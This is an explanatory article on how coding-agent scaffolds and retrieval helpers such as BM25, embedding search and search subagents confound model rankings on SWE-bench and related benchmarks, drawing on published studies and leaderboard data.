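# Fixed Scaffolding in Coding-Agent Evaluation and the Effect of Retrieval Helpers on Model Comparisons

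## What a coding agent's score measures

A coding agent is a language model that works on software inside a surrounding program called a scaffold, also often called a harness. The scaffold builds the text the model receives, runs the searches and commands the model requests, manages the growing record of the work and determines when the work is over. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are scaffolds that working programmers use. SWE-agent, from Princeton University, is an open-source scaffold built for research.

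Coding-agent benchmarks report the share of a set of programming tasks that each agent solves. The score reflects both a language model and the scaffold it needs to attempt the tasks, though readers tend to treat the results as a ranking of models alone. Models on the same leaderboard have often used different scaffolds, so evaluators who want to compare the models try to hold the scaffold fixed. They need to take particular care with the part that finds relevant code for the model, because finding the right code is already a substantial part of the task.

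### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from one benchmark, *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and selected the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

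Each task consists of the issue text, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The reference patch, or "gold patch", is the human-written change that resolved the issue. It is usually small, with an average of 33 edited lines in 1.7 files. The agent has to write its own patch, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks on which that patch passes the benchmark's hidden tests.

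Some of the tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI (2024) released a checked subset in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500.

### From issue text to hidden tests

One Verified task, django__django-11451, is short enough to follow in full. Django is a framework for building websites in Python, and its function `ModelBackend.authenticate()` checks a username and password at login. Augustin pointed out in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that the function queries the database even when it has no username to look up. The commit message for the fix also mentions a needless call to the password hasher. The reference patch adds two lines to one file, `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, so that the function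 returns immediately if the username or the password is missing.

The scaffold generates the prompt that begins an agent's run. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, describes a simple version. The group gives the model the issue, the repository, a list of tools and a token budget, and tells it not to modify the tests. It also cuts off network access and deletes all project history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

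Software then converts the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model takes in these numbers and produces new ones, which the software turns back into text. Every model has a context window, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines as the maximum number of tokens for one such call, input and output together. A codebase of 438,000 lines is far too long for most windows, so the scaffold (or the person who configured it) has to choose what goes into the first prompt.

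The model's output is either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the repository for `def authenticate`. The model cannot run the search itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle is called the agent loop, and according to Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, it can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request.

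On each round, the scaffold again controls what the model sees. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold whose search commands return at most 50 results. If a search finds more, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a narrower query. Its file viewer displays 100 lines at a time. In the Django task, the lines to change are near line 40 of `backends.py`, so a model that opened the file at the top would see them immediately. If they were at line 900, the model would have to scroll or jump there first.

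The prompt grows with every round, so most scaffolds also shorten it. SWE-agent keeps the last five tool results and collapses each older one into a single line. Codex waits until the conversation passes a token threshold and then replaces it with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and counted seven strategies for managing this growth. The deliberately minimal mini-swe-agent removes nothing and crashes when the context window overflows. If a model reads the function in `backends.py` early and then spends ten steps looking elsewhere, the function's text will no longer be in its context in SWE-agent but will still be there in mini-swe-agent.

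How much a careless mistake lowers a model's score depends on the scaffold. If the model sends an edit with a syntax error, SWE-agent discards the edit and shows the model the error with the surrounding lines. If the output does not parse as a command, SWE-agent prompts the model again until it returns a valid one. Rombaut describes how Aider, a command-line assistant, runs a code checker and the tests after an edit and sends any failures back to the model, up to a set number of times. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, has the model write 20 candidate patches by default and submits the one that wins a majority vote.

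The loop normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. It can also end because the run has used up its effort budget, which is a limit on turns, tokens, time or money. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed when that ran out. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million that the model rereads from a cache, and submits the current state of the code once a run exceeds either limit. It reports that, in practice, only runs stuck in a loop or otherwise broken exceed these limits.

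The hidden tests run only after this. Some fail on the old code and should pass once it is repaired. The rest already passed and check whether the agent's changes broke anything. The agent resolves the task if every test passes. This yes-or-no grade doesn't show whether the model found `backends.py` by itself or received it in the first prompt.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reduces the scaffold to three functions. Its experiments use medical tasks, but the definition is general. The state of the run, *s*, consists of the history, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. The first function, *C*, builds a context *c* = *C*(*s*), and the model responds to *c* with an action *a*. The second, *U*, carries out the action and updates the state, and the third, *T*, determines whether to stop. The model enters the cycle at only one point, where it has access to *c* but not to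 *s*.

### What results on Verified are still good for

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of them. Second, the tasks come from public repositories, which model developers use as training data, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or the exact wording of the issue from memory for some tasks. Given the Django task's identifier and part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 named the file, the function and the exact condition that the patch adds. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

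A Verified score is therefore weak evidence of a current model's ability, but better evidence about method, such as the choice of scaffold. If one model resolves 60 percent of the tasks in one scaffold and 50 percent in another, what it memorized in training is the same in both runs, so a gap too large for chance has to come from the scaffold. Memorization can still distort the size of the gap. A model that has memorized which file to edit gains little from a search tool, so Verified scores probably understate how much retrieval helps.

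### Confounding

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M in scaffold H. The score depends on both, but published scores often name only the model. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, conclude that comparing two such scores means comparing two systems rather than two models. They list nine scaffolds in which the same model scored from 58 to 80 percent on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

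Suppose that model A has run only in scaffold X, and model B only in scaffold Y:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | not run |
| Model B | not run | 55% |

Model A's published score is 7 points higher, but whether A is the better model depends on the two empty cells. If model B would score 54 percent in X and model A 63 percent in Y, then A leads by 8 points in either scaffold. If B would instead score 70 percent in X and A only 47 percent in Y, then B leads by 8 points in either scaffold, and A's published score is higher only because X adds 15 points to whichever model runs in it. The two published scores fit both cases equally well. The model and the scaffold are confounded, which means they vary together, so nobody can separate their effects on the score.

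The arithmetic shows where the missing information sits:

B(model A, X) − B(model B, Y) = [B(model A, X) − B(model B, X)] + [B(model B, X) − B(model B, Y)]

The first bracket compares the models in one scaffold, and the second compares the scaffolds with one model. Both contain B(model B, X), a run that nobody made. In the first story the 7 points are 8 − 1, and in the second they are −8 + 15. Which model is better could also depend on the scaffold. If B would score 58 percent in X and A 50 percent in Y, then A would win in one scaffold and B in the other.

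Public data look much like this table. The SWE-bench team's Verified leaderboard ranges from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them, and the team keeps a separate "Bash Only" list for comparing models. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs from the public Verified results and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds had run with only one model. Studies of agent behaviour have the same gap. Rombaut cites one that compared OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Prometheus, another scaffold, running DeepSeek-V3.

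### Kinds of retrieval helper

An agent that is to repair `authenticate()` must first find it. Eight of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's study leave this mostly to the model, which searches with general commands such as `grep` and `find`. The others do some of the selecting themselves. Any part of a scaffold that selects code or documents for the model is a retrieval helper, and five kinds are common:

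- A keyword index ranks files by the words they share with a query, as BM25 did for Jimenez and colleagues, who used the issue text as the query and found that in almost half the tasks, with room for 27,000 tokens, it returned none of the files the reference patch edits.
- Embedding search, in the form that *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) describes, cuts the repository into chunks, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and returns the chunks closest to the query.
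- A reranker reorders or shortens a first list of results, as in SWE-Fixer, a system described in *CodeScout* (2026), where a language model with 7 billion parameters picks the relevant files from those that BM25 found.
- A summariser replaces code, tool output or earlier conversation with a shorter text.
- A search subagent is a second agent with a context window of its own, which runs the searches, reads the raw output and returns only a condensed result.

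Scaffolds also combine exact text search with search by meaning. The search tool in *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) can find candidates that match an exact text pattern, then rank them by meaning with a small embedding model.

Rerankers, summarisers and search subagents often run on a helper model, a second language model used alongside the model under test. Ten of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's study use more than one model, whether to save money, retry a failed task or check for danger, and the version of Codex in the study used four. A single cell B(M, H) can therefore reflect the work of several models, though the leaderboard may name only one.

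## Three ways to hold retrieval fixed

An evaluator can hold retrieval fixed in three ways, and the three can produce different rankings of the same models. With shared text, the evaluator picks the code for each task in advance and puts it in every model's prompt. With a shared tool, every model gets the same search commands or index but writes its own queries and chooses what to open. With native retrieval, each model runs in the product its developer built and searches however that product allows.

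In the Django task, shared text would give every model the same files, whether or not `backends.py` was among them. With a shared tool, one model might search for `def authenticate` and another for `username is None`, so they would read different code. With native retrieval, the search method also differs. Cursor, a code editor, uses embedding search, while Claude Code and Codex use a search subagent, according to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*.

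### What each comparison estimates

A model affects its patch by two routes:

model → queries → context → patch

model → patch

One model can write a better patch than another because its queries get more useful code into its context, or because it reasons better about the same code.

Statisticians have names for the effects along such routes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference it makes when patients take aspirin as they normally would. Its controlled direct effect is the difference it makes when every patient takes the same prescribed amount. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines this second quantity for an intermediate variable held at the value *m*:

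CDE(*m*) = E{Y(1, *m*) − Y(0, *m*)}

Y(1, *m*) is the outcome with the treatment, Y(0, *m*) is the outcome without it, and E takes the average. In a coding benchmark, the choice between two models corresponds to the treatment, the context to the aspirin, and a passing patch to recovery. The three designs then estimate different effects:

| Design | Same for every model | Free to differ | Effect it estimates |
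|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Retrieved code | Patch | The model's effect with context held constant |
| Shared tool | Search tool | Queries, context, patch | The model's effect including its own searching |
| Native retrieval | Task | Search tool, queries, context, patch | The effect of the whole product |

When each model uses its native retrieval, the comparison is B(model A, X) − B(model B, Y), which confounds the model with the scaffold. This is still the right comparison for a programmer choosing between two finished products.

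Pearl also notes that a controlled direct effect can depend on the value at which the intermediate variable is held. A drug that works only with aspirin has no effect when everyone's aspirin intake is held at zero. Similarly, if the shared text leaves out the function that needs repair, nearly every model fails and the models look equally good.

### A model that finds and a model that fixes

Suppose that model A finds the right code with probability 0.9 and, once it has the code, fixes it with probability 0.5. Model B finds the code with probability 0.6 and fixes it with probability 0.7. A task counts as solved only if both steps succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

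| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model searches for itself | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Shared retriever that succeeds 70% of the time | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Shared text that always contains the right code | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A leads by 3 points when the models search for themselves, and B leads by 14 points with the shared retriever. Both rankings are correct, because they measure different things. A is the better choice for someone who will let the model search with this tool, and B is better for someone who already has a retriever and needs a model to write the patches. B's lead depends on the retriever, and would grow to 20 points if the retriever never failed.

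An evaluator could also give B the code that A found. B would then score 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, higher than either model scores alone. Pearl explains that medical researchers can rarely run the equivalent experiment, because they would have to test the same patients both with and without treatment. An evaluator can do it much more easily with software, by recording the context from one model's run and replaying it to another.

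Such swaps show where A's 3-point lead comes from. With B's searches, A would score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A's better searching therefore adds 15 points to its score, while its weaker fixing puts it 12 points behind B when both use B's searches. Starting from A's searches gives a different split, 21 points for searching and −18 for fixing, because the success rates of the two steps are multiplied. Both splits add up to 3.

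The example assumes that a model's chance of fixing the code doesn't depend on how the code was found or what else is in the prompt. Several of the experiments below show that this assumption doesn't hold for real models.

### Scoring files with BM25

For shared text, the evaluator needs a retriever that doesn't depend on any of the models under test. A common choice is the keyword index BM25. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives the version that Lucene, a widely used search library, computes. Each query word *q* adds this amount to the score of file *D*:

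IDF(*q*) × TF / (TF + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*D*| / *L*))

TF is the number of times the word occurs in the file, |*D*| is the length of the file, and *L* is the average length of all files. The setting *k*₁ controls how quickly further occurrences of a word stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how much a long file loses for its length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. If *n* of the *N* files contain the word, then

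IDF(*q*) = ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) + 1)

The file's score is the sum over all the words in the query.

Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, use *k*₁ = 1.0 and *b* = 0.3. Their benchmark has 102 tasks that ask a model to make existing code run faster or use less memory. To see the formula at work with these settings, imagine a repository of 3,000 files, 29 of which contain the word `authenticate`. One of them is twice the average length and contains the word four times:

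IDF = ln(2971.5 / 29.5 + 1) = 4.62

Word score = 4.62 × 4 / (4 + 1.0 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 2)) = 4.62 × 4 / 5.3 = 3.49

If the file contained the word eight times, the score would rise only to 3.98. If `user` occurred in half of all files, its IDF would be 0.69, and four occurrences would add only 0.52 to the score. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the unusual words in an issue, which works well if the issue names the faulty function and badly if it only describes a symptom.

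The name BM25 doesn't fully specify a retriever. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) gives a version with an extra factor of *k*₁ + 1 in the numerator, which multiplies every score equally and so doesn't affect the ranking. The paper's settings, *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, can affect the ranking. With them, the long file in the example scores 15 percent less than a file of average length with the same four occurrences, compared with 6 percent less under the *SWE-Opt* settings.

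The retrieved text also depends on how the program splits text into words. Lù's default pattern treats an underscore as part of a word, so a search for `authenticate` would miss a file that contains only `authenticate_user`. If others are to repeat a shared-text comparison, the evaluator has to publish all these choices, or just the retrieved text.

### The cut at the context limit

After the retriever ranks the files, the scaffold fills the prompt from the top of the list until it reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 27,000 tokens and the three best files have 12,000, 9,000 and 8,000 tokens. Only the first two fit. If the fault is in the third file, no model sees it, and each has to guess or fail.

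The evaluator also has to measure the limit the same way for every model. Jimenez and colleagues note that the Llama tokenizer produces 42 percent more tokens, on average, than GPT-4's does for the same text. If an evaluator counted 27,000 tokens with each model's own tokenizer, the models would receive different amounts of code.

Jimenez and colleagues used this design for the original SWE-bench experiments in 2023. They ranked the files with BM25, added as many as would fit within each of three limits, and had the model write a patch in a single response. They also checked how many of the files edited by the reference patch BM25 had found:

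| Context limit (tokens) | Average share of edited files found | Tasks with every edited file found | Tasks Claude 2 resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 29.6% | 26.1% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 44.4% | 39.8% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 51.1% | 45.9% | 1.22% |

With a higher context limit, BM25 found more of the right files, but Claude 2 resolved fewer tasks. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble picking out the faulty code from everything around it. They tested each model at every limit that fitted its context window and reported its best result. The design therefore allowed models to be compared on different text, though in practice the shortest limit worked best.

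### Oracle context

A poor retriever can hide differences between models, because no model can repair code it can't access. Oracle context removes this problem by using the reference patch to choose the code. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the complete files that the patch edits, and Claude 2's resolve rate rose from 1.96 to 4.8 percent. When they kept only the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, the rate rose to 5.9 percent. These rates are low by current standards, but the increases show how much the original score depended on retrieval.

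Jimenez and colleagues warn, however, that the edited files supplied as oracle context may not include everything a model needs to understand the code, since a function often relies on others in other files. Oracle context is also unrealistic, because a programmer doesn't know in advance which files to change, and knowing which ones can hint at the solution.

The word "oracle" also refers to different sets of files. In *SWE-Opt* it means the files the developer changed. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the files that run during a test, identified by tracing the program. The models it tests don't write patches. In one task, they predict the expected value hidden from a test, which often requires following the program through several files.

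Wang and colleagues tested seven models with oracle context, which put the relevant files in the prompt, and then with text chosen by BM25. They used BM25 as the only retriever because it is simple and reproducible, and a more complex system could have confounded the comparison. Even with oracle context, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got only 69.1 percent of its answers correct. With 10,000 tokens of BM25 results, it fell to 58.5 percent. All seven models did worse with BM25, but their ranking stayed the same.

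The order changed when the limit rose to 30,000 tokens. At the lower limit, Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, a version of Qwen-2.5-14B trained further on code, led the general version 40.4 to 36.0 percent. At the higher limit, it trailed 37.8 to 40.3 percent. Both models received the same text at each limit, but the general version did better with the extra code and the Coder version did worse. As Pearl describes, the result depends on the value held fixed, so a shared-text ranking applies to the text the evaluator chose.

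Training can also suit a model to one kind of context. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned SWE-Llama 13b on prompts containing oracle files. With oracle context, it resolved 91 tasks, not far behind Claude 2's 110. With BM25 results, it resolved 0.70 percent of tasks, while Claude 2 resolved 1.96 percent. SWE-Llama had learned in training to edit every file in its prompt, which is a problem when many of those files are irrelevant.

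### When models write their own queries

When all models use the same search tool, differences in how they search still affect their scores. The models must also search the same collection, which is easy to arrange for coding tasks because each has a fixed snapshot of the repository. Research agents that search the open web have no such snapshot. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the web with a fixed set of human-checked documents, so that evaluators can change the agent or the retriever separately.

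*SWE-Opt* shows how far a ranking can move between shared text and a shared tool. Sarıkayak and colleagues first gave models a single prompt with either oracle files or BM25 results. They then ran three of the models in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, where each had to find the code itself in at most 50 steps. The table shows how often the code still passed its tests after the model's change:

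| Model | Oracle context | BM25 | Own search in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4% | 68.6% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 55.9% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 50.0% | 57.8% | 94.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash came last of the three with oracle context and first when it worked as an agent. Better searching can't fully explain this reversal, because the oracle context already contained the files to change. In OpenCode the models could also run commands and revise their work, so they could catch mistakes that would remain in a single response. The two setups therefore differ in how the models work as well as in retrieval.

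The measure is also weaker than a resolve rate, because a change can pass these tests without making the code faster, and most did. In OpenCode, 15 to 18 percent of each model's changes measurably changed running time. The one-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the last column is one task out of 102.

The choice of shared tool can also reverse a ranking. *Deep Agentic Search* tested four models on 720 questions about Python repositories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. In one condition, the models searched an index by meaning. In the other, a planning agent sent a subagent to explore the files. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first with the index, with 89.3 percent of its answers passing, and last with the subagent, at 39.7 percent. Qwen3-235B scored 68.8 percent with the index and ranked first with the subagent, at 58.2 percent.

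Both conditions gave every model the same tools, so both rankings are fair in that sense. But each ranking applies only to the tool used, not to searching ability in general. The subagent also ran on the model under test, so its quality varied from model to model. The two conditions also differed in more than search, since the planning agent had its own task list and file system.

### Measuring the search separately

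A resolve rate combines finding the relevant code and fixing the problem in a single number. *ContextBench* (2026) measures the finding directly. Its 1,136 tasks were chosen for difficulty from four existing benchmarks and cover 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, experienced developers marked the code needed to solve it.

The developers started from the reference patch and traced what the edited code depends on. They then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and had it attempt a patch several times. If at least one attempt passed the tests, a second developer removed anything unnecessary. If none did, other developers marked the code again, up to twice, and the group settled on a final version. The marked code is therefore a fuller selection than the edited files alone.

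The code marked for a task might depend on which correct patch is used. *ContextBench* checked this on 82 tasks with two working patches, marking the code for each patch separately. The two selections overlapped by 95 percent on average, so the choice of patch made little difference in those cases.

Software then recorded the code each agent opened and compared it with the marked code. Recall is the share of the marked code that the agent opened, and precision is the share of the opened code that the developers had marked. An agent that opened every file would have perfect recall but very low precision.

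The team ran four models in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on a subset of 500 tasks. This is a shared-tool comparison in which the models search with ordinary shell commands:

| Model | Search rounds per task | Lines per round | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47.2% |
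| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 36.4% |

The models searched very differently with the same commands. GPT-5 read large pieces of code in a few rounds, while Mistral's Devstral 2 took almost four times as many rounds and read about a tenth as much in each. The two models with the higher recall also resolved more tasks. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved nearly the same share of the marked lines, so the 6-point gap between their resolve rates probably has more to do with precision or with what they did after finding the code.

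Finding code also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *ContextBench* measures how much of the context an agent retrieves goes unused in its final patch. This drop was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. The find-and-fix example leaves out this loss. A model can open the right file and then write a patch without using it, and an evaluator who sees only the failed test can't distinguish this from a failed search.

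The team also held the model constant and changed the scaffold, running five agents on GPT-5 with the same 500 tasks:

| Agent | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 49.0% |
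| Prometheus | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 51.2% |

The more elaborate scaffolds mostly failed to retrieve better context than mini-SWE-agent. Agentless uses embedding search, Prometheus searches a graph of the repository, and SWE-agent and OpenHands have special commands for moving through files. *ContextBench* calculates recall, precision and F1, which combines the two, for files, blocks such as functions, and lines. On six of these nine measures, mini-SWE-agent was the best or within 0.001 of the best. *ContextBench* suggests that current scaffolds may be over-engineered for retrieval.

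The resolve rates give less support to that conclusion. Prometheus had the lowest precision for files and lines but resolved the most tasks, 20 more than mini-SWE-agent. With 500 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 4-point lead could be partly or wholly due to chance. If the lead is real, it may come from Prometheus's slightly higher file recall or from parts of the scaffold unrelated to search. Low precision may also be less harmful than it looks, because an agent sometimes has to read code to rule it out, and *ContextBench* counts that code as irrelevant.

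## Why evaluators use a common scaffold, and when it treats models unequally

The most direct way to stop the scaffold from confounding a comparison is to run every model in the same one. This extends the shared-tool design to the whole scaffold, including its prompts, loop and limits. The practice was rare when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, set up HAL, a public leaderboard covering nine benchmarks. Before then, evaluators had run four or more of the models on HAL in a single scaffold for only two of the nine benchmarks.

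The case for a common scaffold has three premises:

1. Changing the scaffold can move a model's score by more than the leading models differ from each other.
2. If every model runs in the same scaffold, the scaffold can't be what separates their scores.
3. The scaffold suits every model about equally well, so a model that leads in it would also lead in another.

If all three hold, a ranking in the common scaffold is a ranking of the models.

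### How far the scaffold moves one model's score

A well-known example is SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench, whose public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Zhang and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9 percent in the scaffold of SEAL, Scale's leaderboard, and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference between scaffolds is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models on SEAL.

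The lower figure, 45.89 percent (plus or minus 3.6 points), comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, for a run in SWE-agent. The higher one is hard to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from Morph, a company that sells a search subagent, and a chart by Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Quesma gives the run's settings.

Several other groups have run the same model on the same benchmark. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports that Augment Code, which makes the coding agent Auggie, tested the model in three products. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Wizwand's collection of published scores, *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, includes two more results.

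| Scaffold | Source | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Wizwand | 50.2% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| SWE-agent | Wizwand | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Quoted by Zhang and colleagues | 55.4% |

Six of the eight results, each from a different scaffold, lie within about 2 points of each other. The two outliers are the pair that Zhang and colleagues compare. SWE-agent and Claude Code each appear twice, and each scaffold's two results differ by more than 5 points. The example is therefore poor evidence that the choice of scaffold matters much for this model, and better evidence that settings not specified by the scaffold's name affect the results.

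HAL found larger gaps between scaffolds. Its team ran models on a small subset of Verified in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and a "generalist" agent meant for many kinds of task. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in SWE-agent and 34 percent in the generalist, GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 percent, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the generalist. They cite Kapoor and colleagues for these figures, but Sonnet 4.5 isn't among the nine models in that paper, so its scores presumably come from HAL's ongoing *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard.

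Evaluators want a common scaffold because comparing scores from different scaffolds can reverse the order of two models. Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points when both run in SWE-agent, and by the same margin when both run in the generalist. But someone who compared Sonnet 4.5 in the generalist (34 percent) with GPT-5 in SWE-agent (46 percent) would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 was better.

The size of the drop is less informative, because SWE-agent has special commands for editing repositories and the generalist doesn't specialise in code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who also analysed HAL data, point out that a scaffold's measured effect depends on the baseline. Many scaffolds would look excellent compared with a baseline that can't call tools.

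Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) puts the scaffold's effect on SWE-bench Verified scores at up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, but doesn't name the scaffolds behind those maximums. Morph describes a September 2026 test with smaller differences, in which a team at the research institute imec ran 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks with two open models. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 tasks in Claude Code, 31 in Codex and 28 in Pi. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32 in the same scaffolds. With so few tasks, chance could explain all of the differences in this test.

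The scaffold sometimes matters more than the model. Evaluators can't know in advance when it will, which is reason enough to control the scaffold.

### What the common scaffolds hold fixed

A reference scaffold is a published scaffold that evaluators use to run every model they compare. The most common is mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a shell and a simple loop. The SWE-bench team uses it for the "Bash Only" list. It is also used for every entry in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark that Epoch AI follows. SWE-rebench, another benchmark built from GitHub issues, also has a fixed scaffold.

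| Reference scaffold | Tools | What else the evaluator fixes or records |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Bash Only list | Shell | One system prompt |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSWE | Shell | Four runs of every task, with a separate entry for each reasoning effort |
| Terminus-2, CAIS | Shell | 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes per task |
| SWE-agent or mini-SWE-agent, SEAL | Special commands, or shell only | 250 turns, or 50 for some models |
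| Epoch AI's own loop | Shell and two file-editing tools | Token limits and a numbered version |

In the Django task, a model in mini-SWE-agent would find `authenticate()` with `grep` and change `backends.py` with another shell command. In Epoch AI's loop, it could make the same change with an editing tool.

Evaluators choose plain scaffolds partly to avoid tuning. If they adjusted the prompts and tools for each model, they could keep making changes until its score rose, which Epoch AI calls hill-climbing on the evaluation. Some models would then get more tuning than others. Vals AI, a company that tests models, says its setup puts the burden "squarely on the model rather than the harness". But a plain scaffold still tests a particular skill. Vals AI also observes that the models that do well in its setup tend to be good with shell commands.

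A leaderboard that starts with a common scaffold can later mix scaffolds, as SEAL did. Scale Labs began with SWE-agent, but the leaderboard's footnotes mark the top five entries as runs in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4's 59.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's 45.9 percent therefore come from different scaffolds. Some entries also had a budget of 50 turns and others 250, which can affect scores too.

The scaffold also calls each model through an API, the interface a provider offers to other programs. Many providers accept one standard format, Chat Completions, so evaluators can use the same code for all of them. But using the same code can put one developer's models at a disadvantage. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 percent on Verified from using its newer format. MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the standard one on another benchmark, tau-bench.

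Changes by the provider can have the same effect. Kapoor and colleagues describe how OpenAI broke several scaffolds for o3 and o4-mini by removing the `stop` setting from the interface for those models. They also found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice. For open models, Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation, because some providers cut responses short or return errors that count as failures.

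### Why the version has to be fixed too

Scaffolds change faster than models. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, examined five open-source scaffolds, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then ran 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same 50 Verified tasks with the same model.

The resolve rate showed no statistically significant improvement across releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. With 50 tasks, a single release's resolve rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points between two releases. Token use is a firmer reason to keep the scaffold version constant. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, so under a token limit they would run out sooner and could score lower with the same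 model.

Releases that added more features tended to have higher resolve rates, with a correlation of 0.44. Results got worse most often after changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. In every decline that Ben Sghaier and colleagues document, the update had passed the project's automated tests, so developers may not notice that it has affected the agent. Users do notice these declines but usually attribute them to the model.

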